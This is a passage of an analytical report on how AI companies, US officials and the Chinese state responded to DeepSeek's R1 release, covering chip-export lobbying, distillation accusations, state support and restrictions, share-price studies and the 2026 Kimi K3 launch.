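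Nvidia held these views before R1. The National's *Trump meets Nvidia's Jensen Huang as DeepSeek rocks AI market* (2025) reports that the company attacked President Biden's chip rules in his last days in office. DeepSeek gave Nvidia and Anthropic a new example for an argument they were already having. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) urged the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule. Nvidia responded by accusing Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling.

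### Huang's meetings with Trump

Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January, four days after Nvidia's record fall. *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday* (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025) reported that the government was investigating whether DeepSeek had evaded export controls. A source said the two men discussed DeepSeek and tighter controls on chip exports (The News International, *Trump and Nvidia CEO discuss DeepSeek, AI chip exports during meeting*). Trump called it a good meeting and said he could not predict what would happen.

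In February two senators, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley, cited DeepSeek in asking the administration to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. Two sources told NPR that officials had already been preparing such a rule for months, but that the White House put it on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club (OPB, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown*, 2025). One of the sources said Nvidia had also promised to invest in American data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that the dinner cost $1 million a head. Data Center Dynamics' *US govt decides not to further restrict Nvidia H20 exports to China* noted that it was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump there.

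NPR's story ran on 9 April, the day the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Either NPR's sources were wrong, or officials changed their minds within hours, or one part of the government did not know what another was doing. Nvidia did not get what it wanted, though anyone who stopped following the story that day would have thought the company had clearly bought a policy.

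The later meetings went better for Nvidia. In July, the administration promised H20 licences after Huang met Trump at the White House, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. The two discussed export controls again on 3 December, and five days later Trump allowed sales of the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025) reported that officials had been considering the H200 before the December meeting. Presidents tend to meet the people affected by a decision shortly before making it, so the timing of these meetings is weak evidence that they caused the decisions.

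### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Three leading American AI developers replied in March: OpenAI (Lehane, 2025), Anthropic (2025) and Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information*, 2025). Their submissions show how each used DeepSeek in its arguments.

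| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and China | R1 shows that America's lead is narrow and shrinking; DeepSeek is "state-controlled" | R1 is not itself dangerous, but answered most questions about biological weapons | Does not name DeepSeek; mentions China only in connection with patents |
| Chip exports | Keep the diffusion rule's three groups, but move more countries into the top one | Restrict the H20 and review small orders that need no licence | Avoid burdens on American cloud companies |
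| State AI laws | Exempt companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | No request | Override state laws on the most advanced models |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | No request | Keep fair use and exceptions for data mining |
| Government testing of models | Voluntary | Build the capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary |

OpenAI made the most use of DeepSeek in lobbying the government. State legislators had proposed 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that such laws would help China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. On copyright, he wrote that if Chinese developers could train on anything and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

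Both arguments have some merit, since a law that binds only one competitor puts that competitor at a disadvantage, but neither shows how large the disadvantage would be. American companies could also pay for copyrighted work without necessarily losing their lead. Lehane's description of DeepSeek as state-controlled went further than the evidence, and even the Homeland Security Department later called the company privately owned.

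OpenAI also suggested giving allied countries unrestricted access to American chips only if they banned Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. Such bans would have removed a cheap competitor from OpenAI's best foreign markets. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* points out that neither company mentioned the threat free models posed to its own business.

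Google's submission asked for relief from state laws and for copyright exceptions without mentioning DeepSeek. IBM also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found that both requests were common across the industry. Lehane said OpenAI's proposals came from, or updated, its Economic Blueprint, which the company first published a week before R1. So DeepSeek gave OpenAI a new reason for its requests, but the industry would have made most of them anyway.

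Anthropic's request about the H20 is more closely connected to R1. Anthropic argued that the H20 was good at generating text, which is a large part of the work in training reasoning models by trial and error. But Amodei had already called for stronger chip controls in early January, so even here R1 mostly affected which chip Anthropic singled out.

### The distillation accusations

OpenAI published no evidence when it first accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. Amodei took no position on the accusation in his essay and said he would take DeepSeek at its word.

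DeepSeek replied in September 2025, during the peer review of its R1 paper, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text those models had written. This could explain why R1 sometimes sounded like ChatGPT, but not the suspicious accounts that OpenAI described to the House committee.

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected other replies from Chinese engineers and investors in private chat groups. One engineer argued that DeepSeek could have built R1-Zero without OpenAI's data, because that model learned by trial and error. This is a good answer to the claim that distillation explains R1's reasoning, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek never distilled anything. Someone else cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study that found signs of heavy distillation in most leading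 models, but not in Claude or Gemini. An intellectual property lawyer thought a copyright claim would be difficult if DeepSeek had used only the models' outputs and not their code or weights.

OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek was harder to defend because OpenAI also asked to keep training on copyrighted work without permission. The cases differ because DeepSeek, if the complaint is accurate, broke a contract and used OpenAI's outputs to build a direct substitute. Authors and publishers, however, say that chatbots trained on their work substitute for it too.

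In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models. Later that month Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders could not check those records. Critics pointed to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors in 2025 over pirated books.

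Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, or less than 1 per cent of the total. But DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could noticeably improve a later model. The exchanges do not show how DeepSeek made the original R1.

Anthropic cited the accusation as another reason for export controls, because a company needs chips to distil models on a large scale and to train on the results. But distillation makes controls less effective, since it lets a company with fewer chips benefit from work that others did with more. Anthropic could reduce distillation most directly by policing its customers' accounts, which it was also trying to do.

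### Whether security was a cover for business

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use the contest with China to avoid regulation, promising that a country that drops safety rules will gain a lasting lead and become more secure. Abiri thinks this promise is false and survives because it serves powerful interests. He cites as an early example Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

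The argument fits OpenAI's submission well. In 2023 Altman had asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. Two years later his company asked for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation, and cited China as a reason. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, but the new position also suited its business.

Abiri's case against Anthropic is weaker and rests partly on a shortened quotation. He writes that Anthropic urged the government to remove regulatory "barriers to rapid AI deployment". In Anthropic's submission, the sentence continues "at the federal agencies" and is about how slowly the government buys and adopts AI. Anthropic would profit from faster government purchases, but it was not asking for weaker rules on AI developers. It even wrote that the government should require companies like itself to test their models if evidence showed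 critical risks to national security.

A company's request is better evidence of sincerity if it would hurt the company itself than if it would hurt only its rivals. Mandatory testing would slow Anthropic's own releases, although a large company can bear the expense more easily than a start-up. Restricting the H20 would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors without hurting Anthropic, so one would expect it to make that request whether its motive was sincere concern or commercial interest. RAND, a research organisation that sells no AI models, also argued for smarter export controls after R1, which shows that people could reach this view without Anthropic's commercial interest.

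Anthropic also passed up chances to exaggerate. Amodei called DeepSeek's researchers smart and curious, said he did not see them as adversaries, and found Nvidia's 17 per cent fall baffling. He told Jordan Schneider, who writes the newsletter ChinaTalk, that he wrote the essay because people new to the subject had misunderstood it. In written answers to Congress after a June 2025 hearing, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) said that DeepSeek had probably obtained its H800s before the rules banned them, a milder account than the House committee's. But staying calm also served Anthropic's interests in January, because it was raising billions of dollars from investors who might have wondered whether a cheap Chinese model had made the company obsolete.

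In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts by AI executives and found a wide range of attitudes to technology, which is another reason not to treat the companies as one group. Sincere belief and commercial interest can reinforce each other. People who expect AI to decide the balance of power are more likely to found AI companies, and a founder has little incentive to doubt that the company's success is good for the country.

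### Telling influence from agreement

A company's motive matters less for judging what drove policy than whether the company changed what officials did. A company that asks for something officials already want will appear influential even though it has changed nothing. The best evidence of influence is a request that officials first rejected and later granted, with no other good explanation for the change.

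| Request | Main companies asking | Officials' earlier position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 | Anthropic | Already preparing to do so | Licence required, April 2025 |
| Keep the diffusion rule | Anthropic; OpenAI, with changes | Inherited from Biden | Withdrawn, May 2025 |
| Allow H20 sales | Nvidia | Restricted in April 2025 | Licences promised, July 2025 |
| Allow H200 sales | Nvidia | Barred | Allowed, December 2025 |
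| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, IBM | Already opposed to heavy regulation | House passed a ten-year ban on state rules in May 2025, but it did not become law |
| Protect AI training under copyright law | OpenAI, Google | No settled policy | Left out of the AI Action Plan |

Only Nvidia's two requests meet this standard, and the trade negotiations with China could also explain both decisions. They explain the H20 decision fairly well, since Lutnick connected it to rare earths. They explain the H200 decision less well, because a concession is useful in a negotiation only if the other side wants it. Five days before Trump's announcement, Huang told reporters he was unsure whether China would accept the chips, and Beijing then held them back. Nvidia had wanted the sales more clearly than the Chinese government did, so its lobbying is a better explanation for the H200 decision in December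 than for the H20 decision in July. Some of Trump's advisers also believed that China should depend on American chips, and Nvidia may have needed only to strengthen their side of an argument inside the White House.

Companies' influence on the AI Action Plan is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan and said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's submission. Almost every company had asked for faster permits for data centres and more government use of AI, so no single company can take credit for those recommendations. OpenAI had asked the government to examine foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the plan gave CAISI a very similar task. Officials may have taken the idea from OpenAI, but they had already worried about back doors in Huawei's equipment for years. OpenAI and Google both stated in their submissions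 that the government may reuse the contents without attribution, so any borrowed ideas would be hard to trace in the plan.

Anthropic made the fullest security case but had the least success on chips. That it did worse than Nvidia suggests that security arguments from companies were not enough to change policy.

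## How the Chinese state and Chinese companies responded

Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek before most American investors did. On the afternoon of 20 January 2025, hours after the company released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng spoke at a meeting in Beijing chaired by the premier, Li Qiang. Nvidia's shares fell a week later, so the fall cannot have prompted the invitation.

It is harder to establish what Chinese officials did next because they rarely publish their letters to companies or answer questions in open hearings. Much of what outsiders know comes from state media or anonymous sources, so an official's public silence is weaker evidence of inaction in Beijing than in Washington.

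### The premier's meeting on 20 January

Liang had DeepSeek release R1 around noon and then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound, according to Geopolitechs. The premier was collecting opinions on a draft of the Government Work Report, which sets out official plans for the year. Liang was one of nine speakers and the only one from a company that develops language models. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* lists a banker, two robotics specialists, an expert on ancient books and an Olympic gymnast among the other speakers.

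Officials must have chosen the speakers before R1 was public. They may have picked Liang because of V3, the preview of R1, or V2, which had started a price war in China in 2024. Liang may also have timed the release to suit the meeting, though nobody has shown that he did. Either way, the state had noticed DeepSeek before the stock market reacted.

The invitation is weaker evidence that officials had a plan for the company. ChinaTalk called it political recognition, but noted that Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, had attended a similar meeting a year earlier. In January 2026 the premier heard from the founder of MiniMax, another AI company. Yicai's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* described the founder as only the second AI representative to attend, after Liang, apparently without counting Baidu. The organisers seem to invite someone from the industry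 regularly, and DeepSeek was an obvious choice in 2025. The official account of the 2025 meeting mentions technology only in general terms.

### How independent DeepSeek was when it built R1

DeepSeek's chips and much of its engineering skill came from its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. CSIS explains that such trading firms spend heavily on unusual data-centre designs because they profit from acting on information a few billionths of a second before anyone else. That experience probably helped DeepSeek work around the slow connections between its H800 chips. The two companies also shared senior managers, personnel staff and accountants, according to NBC Philadelphia.

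In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, published by Stanford University, Mok thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise, and contrasted the company with Huawei's chip business, which many people regard as state-backed. Liang's interviews from 2023 and 2024 fit this view. He said that basic research made no commercial sense and that innovation needed as little intervention and management as possible. He had little reason then to play down help from the state, because few people outside the industry were paying attention.

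DeepSeek still depended on the state in the same ways as every other Chinese AI company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that regulation and censorship protect Chinese technology companies from their main Western competitors within China. Companies must also register their chatbots with the internet regulator, and they registered 238 in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. These ties to the state are much weaker than those the US House committee alleged. No public evidence shows that officials directed DeepSeek's research or paid for R1.

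### Whether praise followed foreign alarm

State media were praising R1 before the market fell, but after foreign journalists had begun to sound alarmed. On Saturday 25 January the Communist Party tabloid Global Times interviewed Chinese specialists about the model. Global Times' *Hangzhou-based tech start-up DeepSeek unnerves US with low-costs AI model* (2025) begins with foreign headlines from Nature, which reported on 23 January that the model thrilled scientists, and CNBC, which reported the next day that it had caused panic in Silicon Valley. The article then turns to a Chinese academic, Li Baiyang, who said DeepSeek had proved American chip restrictions ineffective. DeepSeek declined to add anything.

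On 27 January the state broadcaster CGTN published a profile of Liang, time-stamped 21:41. If that is Beijing time, it was 8:41 in New York, 49 minutes before Wall Street opened. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025) described the excitement in Silicon Valley but did not mention share prices.

After the fall, state media had a larger audience but mostly the same argument. On 28 January Global Times quoted an industry observer who called DeepSeek's success a failure of President Biden's controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?*. Li Baiyang had already said much the same on the Saturday. On 29 January *Why is Chinese AI startup DeepSeek shaking up the tech world?*, an explainer by Jin, Xiong and colleagues (2025) for the state news agency Xinhua, again opened with foreign praise. The public was enthusiastic too. On the evening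 of 27 January, four of the ten most popular topics on the social network Weibo were about DeepSeek, according to The New York Times' *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment*.

Chinese officials might also have helped cause the alarm abroad. Graphika, which tracks online influence campaigns, told Reuters that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had promoted R1 on X, Facebook and other networks days before the market fall, Business Recorder reported. Graphika found that discussion of DeepSeek on X rose slightly after the release and much more from Friday 24 January. That timing would fit the claim that the state set off the market reaction.

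But the accounts were amplifying existing news coverage, and the published findings don't include an estimate of how many people they reached. AI researchers on Bluesky had also started discussing R1 in its first few days. Graphika had a commercial interest in the story because it sells a service that monitors Chinese state influence. Its *DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* advertised that service alongside the press coverage. State promotion probably added to the attention but wasn't its main source.

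### Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs

Liang met President Xi Jinping on 17 February, three weeks after the market fall, at a large gathering of private business leaders. It was the first such high-level meeting since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). The timing is consistent with a response to R1, but DeepSeek was not the meeting's main subject.

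The six entrepreneurs who spoke came from Huawei, the car maker BYD, the farming company New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Xinhua and the broadcaster CCTV named only some of the guests. Yuyuantantian, a social media account run by CCTV's parent group, revealed that Liang had attended, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*.

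RIETI, a Japanese research institute, took Liang's presence as proof that AI was now central to China's national strategy. His attendance is weak evidence of that, especially as China had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. RIETI also noted that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, drew more attention than Liang. Ma had largely disappeared from public view in November 2020, when his financial company Ant Group lost its chance to list on the stock market. His return suggested that the government wanted to reassure private business after years of strict regulation. The economy was slowing and relations with the United States were getting worse, so Xi had reasons to hold the meeting even if DeepSeek had not released R1, though R1 gave him a recent success to celebrate.

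### Use by local governments and state firms

Officials' decisions to use DeepSeek's models are better evidence of support than their praise, which committed them to nothing. *梁文锋素描* ("A Sketch of Liang Wenfeng") (Wu, 2025) reports that Guangdong, Jiangsu, Inner Mongolia and Jiangxi were among the places that announced on 16 February that they had connected the models to their public services. China's three state telecoms operators and its two largest oil companies announced similar arrangements. The Carnegie Endowment found officials using DeepSeek to help search for missing people and doctors using it to help plan treatment.

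Provinces may have installed DeepSeek's model because it was good and free. Carnegie thinks politics also played a part, because provincial leaders want to attract investment and show Beijing that they are competent. These provincial governments had also rushed to buy AI after the 2017 national plan. Meanwhile, agencies in the United States were competing to show how quickly they could block the app.

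These projects may not have earned DeepSeek much. Anyone could run its models without paying the company, which had told users in January that it did not take on outside projects or help customers install its software. Local governments had to get that work done elsewhere. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the telecoms operators all offered DeepSeek's models through their cloud services, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek's success an opportunity for global AI cooperation* (2026).

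The policies behind the rush predated R1. At an economic conference in December 2024, Chinese leaders promoted "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through traditional industries. Carnegie compares the campaign to a rallying cry because it gave no ministry a specific task. R1 gave local officials a concrete way to act on it.

Two public funding policies were also under way before R1 came out, so neither was a response to it. In early January the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance telling government investment funds to take more risks and stop duplicating one another's projects. A second policy encouraged local governments to give vouchers for computing power to companies that label data for AI training. These policies could matter a great deal to start-ups other than DeepSeek, because local governments supply about 80 per cent of investment in Chinese technology, by ChinaTalk's estimate.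 Private money was scarce, with venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups nearly 50 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, although investors would have negotiated many of those deals before they heard of R1.

### Limits on staff and investors

Official attention soon brought restrictions. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek staff who worked on its models had to hand in their passports, and that officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors before they could meet the company's managers. Carnegie reported that recruiters also had instructions not to approach DeepSeek's employees.

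It is unclear whether the government or High-Flyer took the employees' passports. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* calls the confiscation a strong measure by China in its headline and first attributes it to the government, but then says that High-Flyer collected the passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* left the question open. A company with valuable secrets might do this on its own, much as OpenAI restricted its employees' access to new models, though an American company could hardly keep their passports. The screening of investors is better evidence of state control because the reports attribute it directly to provincial officials.

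Chinese officials worried about the whole AI industry as well as DeepSeek. The Wall Street Journal reported in early March that they had warned leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or sell technology to American companies, and that Washington might detain executives to gain leverage over Beijing.

By 2026 the limits were wider. Some researchers, founders and executives at DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to leave the country, depending on how important their work was, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Information Age. Beijing also demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly stopped two of its founders from leaving China. These measures closely fit the security side of the state channel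 and can be explained without reference to share prices.

Carnegie sees a cycle in Chinese policy in which leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel behind in technology, as they did after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and tighten it when they feel strong. R1 made them more confident, which favored tighter control, but the economy was still weak, which favored looser control. The theory explains why support and control arrived together, but it is hard to test because it would fit almost any mixture of the two.

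### Pressure to use Huawei chips

State influence may have done the most harm in DeepSeek's choice of chips. After R1 came out, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's, according to three people cited by the Financial Times (quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025). DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and postponed the release.

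If the report is right, officials who wanted China to have both leading models and its own chips slowed progress on the models by pushing for the chips. On commercial grounds alone, DeepSeek would have had little reason to try switching to Chinese chips so soon, since it already had Nvidia chips and knew how to use them well. It might still have wanted a second supplier as protection against American export controls.

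In July 2025, before the Financial Times story appeared, Carnegie suggested that R2 might be late because DeepSeek could not get enough advanced chips after Washington restricted the H20. The two explanations are compatible, and both involve a government rather than a competitor. In early 2026 Capacity repeated a report that Beijing had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy Nvidia's H200, which would mean that DeepSeek needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy the chip.

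### How Chinese rivals responded

DeepSeek had already forced its Chinese competitors to cut their prices eight months before R1. It released V2 in May 2024 at 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million tokens. Alibaba's cloud business cut some of its prices by up to 97 per cent, and Baidu and Tencent followed, according to Deutsche Welle (2025). No government ordered those cuts and no stock market crashed, so the 2024 price war is a clearer example of commercial competition than anything that happened in January 2025. It also left these companies with less room to cut prices again, and after R1 they competed mainly by giving products away.

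| Date in 2025 | Company | Change | Could R1 have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Alibaba | Releases Qwen2.5-Max | The date, but not the model |
| 13–14 February | Baidu | Promises a free chatbot from April and open weights from June | Yes |
| Mid-February | Tencent | Adds R1 to its Yuanbao chatbot and tests it in WeChat search | Yes |
| 24 February | Alibaba | Plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years | Probably only in part |

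Alibaba announced Qwen2.5-Max eight days after R1's release, as the Lunar New Year holiday began, which is an odd time to launch a product. A company cannot train a large model in that time, so R1 can only have affected the release date. Alibaba claimed that Qwen2.5-Max outperformed DeepSeek's V3, and presumably did not compare it with R1 because it was not a reasoning model.

Moonshot AI and ByteDance released models within two days of R1, but there is no sign that an official arranged the dates. All three companies were competing for the same customers and had an ordinary reason to finish work before the Lunar New Year holiday. Some analysts still thought the Chinese releases that month were a coordinated campaign, and *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025) quoted the phrase "coordinated psyops".

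Baidu changed the most. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had defended closed models in 2024, and the company charged for the best version of its Ernie chatbot. Within four weeks of R1's release, Baidu announced that it would drop the charge and release an open model. OpenAI promised an open-weight model six weeks later. Baidu made its announcements before Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, so the meeting cannot explain them.

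Tencent offered its users a competitor's model, DeepSeek's R1, even though it had its own language model, Hunyuan. This made commercial sense because Tencent profits from people using WeChat, whichever model answers their questions, and R1's licence let it use the model for free. American cloud companies reasoned the same way, and Microsoft was offering R1 to its customers by the end of January.

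Alibaba's spending plan is the hardest of these decisions to attribute to either the government or the market. It was worth about $53 billion over three years, more than the company had spent on cloud and AI equipment in the previous ten. Alibaba announced it a week after Jack Ma met Xi, when a large investment at home would have pleased the government, but a budget of that size takes more than a week to draw up. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to invest, because it rents out computing power and companies that wanted to run DeepSeek's models were a new source of customers. American spending was still much higher. Alibaba's plan averaged about $18 billion a year, while Amazon alone expected to spend about $100 billion in 2025.

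### Chinese technology shares

Shares in the large Chinese technology companies rose modestly on the day Nvidia's fell. Taboga found that Alibaba gained 2.9 per cent, Tencent 1.4 per cent and Xiaomi 0.7 per cent. Larger gains followed in February, when several companies with some connection to DeepSeek rose by the daily limit on mainland exchanges for several days in a row. Hong Kong technology shares rose again around Xi's meeting, according to The Hindu's *China's Xi meets with private business leaders in Beijing* (2025).

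In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, Dongjun Li studied how the launch affected the share prices of 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China. Of these, 38 supplied computing power, such as chips and servers, 99 sold applications, and 15 did both. Li measured abnormal returns against the CSI 300, an index of the largest mainland companies, with a baseline of 120 trading days ending about a month before R1. Li also measured the full sample against the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies. The table shows the average abnormal return, added up over each period, as a percentage.

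| Period | All firms, CSI 300 | All firms, CSI 1000 | Computing firms, CSI 300 | Application firms, CSI 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–21 January | −1.8 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 13–27 January | −0.1 | −3.0 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| 20 January–11 February | +5.9 | +1.1 | +15.1 | +4.9 |
| 20 January–18 February | +2.6 | +0.8 | +19.2 | −0.5 |
| 20 January–25 February | +3.6 | −4.2 | +28.7 | −1.4 |

Li concluded that R1 had a significant positive effect on Chinese AI companies, but the figures support this only for the longer periods. On average, the companies did not gain around the release itself. Mainland exchanges closed for the day on 27 January before Wall Street opened, then stayed shut for the New Year holiday until 5 February. The longer periods therefore include the first days on which mainland investors could react to both the fall in American shares and a week of holiday news about DeepSeek,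 and the study cannot show which mattered more.

The results also depend on the choice of index. Li wrote that they kept their direction with the CSI 1000, but using that index changes the average return to 25 February from a gain of 3.6 per cent to a loss of 4.2 per cent. Many of these companies are small, and small companies in general may have done well that month.

The results are less certain than they look for another reason. Li's sample sizes show that the statistical test counted each company once for every day in a period, as if 152 companies were 1,672 over 11 days. The *t*-statistic measures how large an average is compared with its likely error, and researchers usually want a value of at least 2. Counting each company once divides it by the square root of the number of days:

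CSI 300, to 11 February: 15.2 ÷ √11 ≈ 4.6

CSI 1000, to 11 February: 3.0 ÷ √11 ≈ 0.9

The gain therefore appears with only one of the two indexes. Even the corrected figures overstate the evidence for it, because shares in the same industry tend to move together.

Shares in Chinese suppliers of computing power did much better than shares in companies that sold applications, even though American chip shares fell because investors expected AI to need fewer chips. Chinese investors may have expected the rush to install DeepSeek to increase demand at home, and they had reason to think the government would favour domestic suppliers. Profits followed in the first half of 2025, when Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, earned a record 1.03 billion yuan after losing 533 million a year earlier. *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (Yeo and Li, 2025) attributes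 this to Beijing's encouragement of home-grown technology during the boom that followed R1.

The 29 per cent gain for computing companies is doubtful, however. The period to 25 February also covers Xi's meeting and Alibaba's spending plan, which may have contributed to the gain. And if the averages for the groups and the full sample are all correct, the 15 companies that sold both computing power and applications must have lost about 27 per cent, which would be strange when the computing companies gained so much and the application companies barely moved.

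### What official praise had become by 2026

Chinese commentators were uneasy from the start about the phrase "Sputnik moment", which cast their country as the Soviet Union. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, a February opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhou (2025) asked DeepSeek's own model about the comparison and reported that its answer seemed unimpressed. Because the model has to follow Chinese content rules, its answer carries little weight as independent evidence.

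By the end of 2025 DeepSeek was a national symbol. An annual language survey named "DeepSeek" China's domestic word of the year, and Xinmin Weekly (2026) quoted people in the industry who thought the country still underestimated DeepSeek's importance.

In 2026 state media used "DeepSeek moment" as a general term for Chinese achievements. Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026), published in June, applied it to GLM-5.2, a cheap coding model from Zhipu AI, and argued that American controls may have sped up Chinese progress. It explained the phrase by analogy with Sputnik. Two weeks later People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected that comparison as Cold War thinking and traced the "DeepSeek moment" to ancient Chinese ideas of harmony and to Xi's vision of shared development. The Xi speeches and letters it quotes with dates are from 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed.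 The party's newspaper attached DeepSeek to a position it already held, as Chuck Schumer had done in the US Senate.

The most combative piece, Global Times' *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights* (2026), appeared on 20 October 2026, a day after the Homeland Security Department released its order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies. It mocked the order, boasted that a new DeepSeek model led the open models in a coding contest, and then called for cooperation. The editorial still gave R1's cost as about $6 million and compared it with the hundreds of millions that OpenAI had invested, the same mismatched comparison that misled many people in January 2025. As in that first week, Chinese praise was a response to what Americans were saying.

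### How far the two systems differed

Chinese and American companies responded to R1 in similar ways. Baidu and OpenAI both offered more for free and promised open weights, large cloud companies in both countries sold access to R1, and the companies spending the most on AI kept spending. In each country, the companies that changed most were those whose paid products R1 could replace. Chinese and American officials also used DeepSeek to promote policies that predated R1.

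The Chinese government could influence its country's AI companies more directly than the American government could. American officials could restrict what DeepSeek bought and who in government used it, but they had no comparable hold over their own laboratories' staff, investors or choice of chips. Chinese officials could put pressure on a private company without publishing a rule. The Chinese state was also an important customer, so when a province or a state oil company adopts a model, it is harder to tell whether the decision was commercial or political.

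The stock market's reaction also explains less of the government's response in China. The premier met Liang, and state media praised R1, before Wall Street reacted. The reported travel limits on staff and pressure to use Huawei's chips came later, but they concerned secrets and self-reliance, and a fall in American shares was good news for Beijing in any case. The fall may have persuaded some officials that DeepSeek was worth guarding, but this would be difficult to detect because the reports rest on anonymous sources, who described what officials did and said little about when they decided to do it.

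## The same test repeated: Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and commentators immediately compared it with R1. Share prices fell, American laboratories released new models, and eight days later the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The main difference from January 2025 was that K3 was not especially cheap.

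### A strong model at an ordinary price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and can take in a million tokens at once. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale.

Outside tests placed K3 slightly lower. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge, it came third behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Only Fable 5 beat it on a test of long office projects. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that K3 also topped a public ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see.

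R1 had been about as close to the best American models as K3 was. The table compares K3's price with those of its competitors, using figures from Taboga. Prices are per million tokens, and the fourth column gives the cost of running each model on the whole index.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the full index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
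| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

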